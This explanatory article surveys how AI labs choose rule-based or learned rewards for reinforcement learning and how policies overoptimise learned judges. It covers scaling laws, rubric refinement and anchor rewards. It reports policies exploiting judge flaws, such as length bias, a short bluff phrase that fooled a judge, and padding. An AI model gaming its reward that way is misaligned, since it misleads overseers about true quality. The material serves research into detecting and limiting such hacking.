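Alibaba's Qwen team chose rewards for Qwen3 (2025) based on how much a judge could know about the correct answer. For tasks such as following a format, the team used rules, which it valued for their precision and resistance to hacking. Where a reference answer existed but a rule would be too rigid, Qwen2.5-72B compared the response with the reference. For requests with no reference answer, the team used a scalar reward model trained on human preferences.

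Qwen2.5-72B is also the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, though Qwen may have used a safer prompt.

To train its reasoning model M1, the Chinese company MiniMax used rules for checkable tasks and a generative reward model for others. It reported in 2025 that the reward model preferred longer responses even when shorter ones were better. The team tried more varied training data and adversarial examples, but the bias often returned once a policy trained against the reward model. The team therefore monitored response length throughout reinforcement learning and recalibrated the reward model whenever responses grew longer without getting better.

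This is useful evidence because the team's checks before training did not catch the judge's flaw. It also shows that a defence built for one exploit can miss another. A length monitor would not detect the bluff, which is only three words longer than the honest email.

### Has DeepSeek reversed its position?

DeepSeek has continued to use learned rewards for general tasks, both in training DeepSeek-V3, before R1, and in the final stage of R1's training. Its objection to them in *DeepSeek-R1* was about reasoning tasks. The table shows how it has divided tasks between learned and rule-based rewards since then.

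| Model | Rule-based rewards | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Reasoning questions with checkable answers | General requests, in the last 400 steps |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Format only | Proofs and self-assessments |
| V3.2 | Reasoning and agent tasks | General tasks |
| V4 | Tasks that rules or tests can easily check | Tasks that are hard to verify |

For general tasks, DeepSeek replaced the scalar helpfulness model with generative judges that use rubrics. It also made training against a learned reward, previously limited to a brief period, a regular part of a much longer run. DeepSeek must have become more confident in its judges, but it has not published a repeat of the Codeforces comparison using one of the new ones, so outsiders can't tell whether the new judges are harder to hack or whether DeepSeek has found ways to cope with the damage from hacking.

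Using a reward model for proofs departs from DeepSeek's earlier position on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had described neural reward models as susceptible to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, without making an exception for any kind of reasoning. It had also cited the need to retrain a reward model as a reason to avoid one. Shao and colleagues retrained their verifier in every round anyway, and used another model to check its output.

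The two positions are compatible if DeepSeek objected mainly to using a learned reward where a simple rule would do. A team has little reason to take on the extra work and risk of a learned judge when a rule can check a short numerical answer, but no comparable rule can check a proof written in ordinary language. DeepSeek hasn't given this explanation, but it is consistent with the company's decision to keep rules for easily checked tasks in both V3.2 and V4.

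Teams also use rule-based rewards to train generative reward models. DeepSeek-GRM is rewarded for matching a known preference, the proof verifier is rewarded partly for matching a mathematician's score, and K2's critic is trained on checkable problems. These rules can make a reward model more accurate on the examples they cover, but a policy can still produce responses unlike any of those examples.

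## How much training can a learned reward bear?

Nobody has established how many steps a policy can train on a learned reward before the reward becomes misleading. A well-known law predicts a turning point, but it measures training by how far the policy has moved from its starting model rather than by steps, and the turning point depends on the reward model. In experiments with rubrics, better criteria raised the quality the policy reached and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it. DeepSeek's 400-step limit for R1 was a precaution, so it doesn't show when the reward would have failed.

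### Five meanings of "large-scale"

DeepSeek objected to using neural reward models in "large-scale" reinforcement learning. "Large-scale" could refer to the number of update steps, the number of rollouts, how far the policy moves from its starting model, the size of the policy or the length of its responses.

The number of training steps, the number of rollouts and how far the policy moves can vary separately. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts, so doubling the batch size would have doubled the rollouts without adding a step. A higher learning rate makes each update larger, so it can move a policy further in the same number of steps. A larger policy may produce exploits that a smaller one would almost never sample, and longer responses leave more room for padding.

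With rule-based rewards, training can go a long way in several of these senses. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers for 7,400 steps, which took 100,000 GPU-hours. At their usual batch size of 768, that would be about 5.7 million rollouts. In other runs they varied the batch size, used a much larger policy and allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They describe the pass rate R on held-out questions with the curve

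R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent, R₀ the initial pass rate and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. Such a curve levels off but never turns down.

The held-out pass rate relies on the same kind of answer check as the reward, so it can't reveal unsound reasoning. Some of the training methods Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours even though the reward was rule-based, so a collapse late in a long run doesn't by itself show that the reward was at fault.

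### DeepSeek's steps and rollouts

R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, which makes

10,400 × 512 = 5,324,800 rollouts

R1 trained with preference rewards for only 400 steps. If the batch size stayed the same, that makes

400 × 512 = 204,800 rollouts

This is an upper limit on the number that learned models scored, because the training also included reasoning questions with rule-based rewards.

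Neither number measures how much training a reward can take before it fails. R1-Zero completed its run with no reported failure of its rewards, and DeepSeek chose where to stop R1's preference training. The Codeforces curve doesn't show a failure point either. So although the first number is 26 times the second, we can't conclude that a rule lasts 26 times as long as a learned reward.

A policy can build on an exploit only by sampling it again, and R1 also had few opportunities to do that. DeepSeek's system sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches, and updated the policy on each batch before sampling again. At that rate, 400 steps include only 25 rounds of sampling, compared with 650 for R1-Zero.

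None of these numbers measures how far the policies moved. DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model, so the KL penalty held the policy close to a recent version of itself, but its total distance from the starting model could keep growing.

DeepSeek later trained V3.2 for thousands of steps in a stage that included a learned judge, so it evidently doesn't treat 400 steps as a limit for all learned rewards.

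### The overoptimisation law

Overoptimisation is expensive to study with human judges, because they must rate true quality repeatedly as training proceeds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a fixed "gold" reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained other reward models on preference labels from the gold model, optimised policies against those models, and used the gold model's scores as the true reward.

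Under reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are positive constants fitted to the data. For small d the first term dominates and the reward rises. As d grows, the second term catches up.

To find the peak, set the slope of the curve to zero:

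α − β log d − β = 0

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Putting d* back into the law gives a true reward of βd* at the peak.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d* = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20.

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |

With these values, the policy gets 81% of the possible gain by a KL divergence of 4, a fifth of the divergence at the peak. Stopping well before the peak therefore gives up little of the gain, so a short period of preference training like R1's looks sensible even if hacking was still far off. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is always e ≈ 2.72 times the value of d at the peak.

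Both coefficients depend on the reward model's size and on how much data it learned from, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a cleaner pattern for size. Small changes in the coefficients can move the peak a long way because it depends on them exponentially. Suppose a larger reward model leaves α at 1 and lowers β by an eighth, from 0.4 to 0.35. The peak moves to d* ≈ 6.41, or a KL divergence of 41, which is double what the policy could use before, and the true reward there rises from 1.79 to 2.24. So no one can use the law to set a threshold for a new reward model without first measuring that model's coefficients.

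The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the law on methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality, the law fitted well, but a quadratic in d had a similar error. A quadratic that starts at zero returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, while the law returns to zero at 2.72 times the distance of its peak. The two can therefore agree around the peak and still predict very different results for longer training.

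### How much preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons between responses. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most K, its expected gain is at most

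σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, moving further can help. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data are the limit, and moving further only adds to the risk of overoptimisation. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to it.

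To test this, the team had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. For each number of comparisons, M, they measured the highest true reward reached by optimising against the trained model. This peak rose almost linearly with √(log M), which grew by only 40% as M grew 500-fold from the smallest dataset to the largest. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact square-root form is less certain than the slow growth.

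The experiment sampled 8,192 responses per prompt from a fixed model instead of training a policy. It then either selected the response that the reward model scored highest or gave high-scoring responses more weight. Even picking the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 8. Selection can find only exploits that the starting model already writes once in several thousand attempts, whereas training can make an exploit more common and then build on it. Aouad and colleagues list policy training as a next step.

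None of these three papers trains a model that writes out long reasoning, so applying the law to R1 means extrapolating to a different kind of policy. A reasoning model's KL divergence covers both its reasoning and its final response, but DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the final summary. R1's KL divergence could therefore have grown large through changes in its reasoning, without R1 exploiting the helpfulness model at all. R1 could also have learned to exploit that model through a small change in the summary's wording that added little to the KL divergence.

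### Rubrics and the best responses

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that overoptimisation comes mainly from a reward model's errors in ranking the best responses. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the penalty's coefficient. As λ gets smaller, the policy puts almost all its probability on responses near the top of the reward model's ranking.

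Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly except for the top tenth, which it puts in reverse order. The response it scores highest is only at the 90th percentile of true quality. As λ falls, the policy's average response improves from the 50th percentile to about the 92.5th, then declines towards the 90th. If the reward model reverses the top half instead, strong optimisation eventually returns the average to the 50th percentile, where it started. Reversing the bottom tenth does almost no harm, because the trained policy hardly ever produces those responses.

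This is a problem for anyone building a reward model, because the policy rarely writes excellent responses before training. Zhang and colleagues used excellent responses from stronger models to refine rubrics. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone, then compared two strong responses and added what distinguished them to the rubric. For one medical question, two responses had the same score until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met.

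The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 chose the trained policy's responses over those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, and the policy's scores on HealthBench and PRBench, two benchmarks with expert-written rubrics. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where they came from a range of strong models.

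| Rubrics used in training | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% | 0.174 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
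| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

The team then trained for longer on the health and finance prompts. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined with a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell rapidly. With the most refined rubrics, they stayed high for much longer and declined only late in training. This is strong evidence of overoptimisation, because quality fell on measures that were not used as the reward. The benchmarks are especially useful because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates.

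These runs vary the number of steps and keep the policy's size fixed. They show that the turning point depends on the rubrics, but "early" and "late" are relative to one set of experiments, so these terms don't give a threshold for another policy, batch size or learning rate.

The refined rubrics slowed training, but the policies trained with them also reached higher scores. In the overoptimisation law, this resembles the effect of a smaller β, which makes the peak both later and higher.

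The explanation based on the best responses fits only part of the data. On pairs of strong responses, the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time before refinement, 49.2% after refinement with four great pairs, and 47.9% after refinement with four diverse pairs. The team counted ties as errors, so a figure below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing. The diverse rubrics were slightly less accurate on strong responses but trained the better policy. Diverse pairs may help because they cover more kinds of response, including some that the policy produces only during training.

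How a team combines the criteria could also matter. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted average, so several minor successes can make up for one failure. An email to a noisy neighbour can score well for being short and friendly even if it never asks him for anything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an average isn't the best choice and point to *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which lets criteria depend on one another in more complex ways. For example, a rubric could award no points for tone unless the email contains a request.

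### Turning a judge's preferences into rewards

The same judge can also produce better or worse policies depending on how a team converts the judge's preferences into rewards. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 human preferences, then used them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on open-ended requests. The policy reasoned before responding, but the judge received only the final response.

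In the usual method, the judge compares each rollout with another response from the same policy, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the rollout being better. A judge that reasons first tends to be nearly certain when it gives its verdict. The team found that 88% of the probabilities from a similar judge, which scored single responses, were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Such rewards barely distinguish a slightly better response from a much better one.

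The team instead counts wins. One version compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt and gives it a reward of 0.1 per win. Another compares it with eight fixed "anchor" responses, which a reference policy generated before training. The table shows results, in percent, for the usual method and for anchors. AlpacaEval2 measures how often another language model rates the policy's responses above GPT-4's, and MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge.

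| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| 3B judge, probability | 31.4 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| 8B judge, probability | 35.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| 3B judge, anchors | 35.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| 8B judge, anchors | 39.4 | 55.4 | 47.8 |

With the larger judge and the usual reward, chat quality rose by 8.4 points while general knowledge fell by 4. R1's Codeforces curve shows a similar pattern, but DeepSeek's figure lacks an outside measure of the rewarded skill. Here the outside measure, AlpacaEval2, also improved, so the policy had not simply learned to exploit flaws in its judge. The loss of knowledge looks more like a side effect of training for something else, although the AlpacaEval2 judge is also a language model and might share some of the reward model's biases.

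Anchors prevented most of that loss with judges of the same sizes. They still did better when the team gave the probability method the same number of judgements, so extra computation doesn't explain the advantage. A drop in an unrelated skill can therefore come from how a team constructs the reward rather than from errors in the judge's preferences.

These results can't show how long the judges remained useful. The team saved the policy every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, so the reported scores leave out any later decline. In the version where rollouts compete with each other, a plot of the training reward would not have revealed overoptimisation either. Eight rollouts always share 28 wins, so their average reward is 28 × 0.1 / 8 = 0.35 whether the responses are getting better or worse, and anyone using such a reward has to measure quality separately.

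Policy size is the least explored of the five meanings in this group of experiments. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 124 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active for each token, to write interactive web applications. A response gets no reward if its format or source code is invalid, and 0.1 if the environment classifies the application as unable to run. A response that passes these checks can earn between 0.2 and 1 for meeting the rubric. An attractive application that doesn't work therefore can't outscore a working one, as long as the language model checking it detects the fault.

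Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 14.4 points on MiniAppBench and by 4.48 on ArtifactsBench, two outside benchmarks for web applications. A large policy can therefore gain from a reward based on rubrics. But the scores are only for the finished model, so they don't show a point at which more training began to hurt, and the experiment doesn't compare policies of different sizes under the same reward. None of the experiments with rubrics or generative judges isolates the effect of response length.

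### Does a stronger judge postpone the decline?

A stronger judge can delay the decline, but a larger or more accurate judge is not always stronger in this sense. In *RRC*, replacing the 3-billion-parameter judge with the 8-billion-parameter one under the probability reward raised the AlpacaEval2 score by 4.4 points but lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.6. With anchors, the larger judge gave better results on both. uPRM, a process reward model, also held up better in training than a more accurate process reward model.

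Sampling more judgements has limits too. Wang and colleagues found that taking the majority of several verdicts improved the policy, though each additional verdict helped less. Adding anchors also helped at first, but with 256 anchors the gains stopped or slightly reversed.

The rubric experiment is the best evidence that a better judge moves the turning point, since the policies improved for longer and reached a higher level. It is also evidence that the improvement has limits, because even policies trained with the most refined rubrics eventually got worse.

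### Does updating the judge help?

When a team updates its judge during training, the errors that the policy can exploit change. The overoptimisation law describes a single reward model, so it doesn't predict how these updates affect the peak in quality. At best, each update corrects the errors that the current policy has begun to exploit, and quality starts to rise again. At worst, the update replaces them with new errors, which the policy then learns to exploit.

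Which of these happens probably depends on where the new information comes from. Rules gave Cui and colleagues and the Kimi K2 team new, mostly correct labels for updating their judges. For essays and advice, someone has to supply new judgements, and if the judge labels the new responses itself, it may repeat its mistakes.

The theory of Aouad and colleagues helps explain why fresh labels could be especially valuable. Their limit on the gain applies when a team chooses which responses to compare before it knows anything about their quality. A team that updates its judge can instead label the responses that the current policy writes and the current judge rates highly. Errors on these responses would do the most damage, so each label may be much more useful than one collected at the start. The proof doesn't cover this case, which Aouad and colleagues leave for future work.

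Work on agents offers some indirect support. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and repeatedly improved the harness around it, including the instructions, tools and memory. After each round, their method added criteria for any new kinds of failure it found and set aside criteria for failures that no longer occurred. On unseen tasks, it beat the best competing method by 4.5 points with one model and 5.3 with another.

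The method also had a safeguard that a judge of open-ended writing usually lacks. It accepted a new harness only if the score rose by more than 0.05 on separate validation tasks, which had their own fixed measure of success. A badly chosen criterion could therefore waste a round, but it couldn't make a worse harness look like an improvement. The competing methods also differed in ways other than whether their criteria changed, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of updating the criteria.

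These studies leave open whether updating the judge prevents overoptimisation on open-ended tasks or only delays it. Researchers could test this by training copies of one policy against a frozen judge and an updated one. Both judges would get the same total number of human labels, so that the updated judge could not do better just because it had more data. The frozen judge would get all its labels at the start, and the updated judge would get them in batches as the policy changed. People who did none of the labelling would then rate both policies at matching KL divergences until quality fell in both runs.
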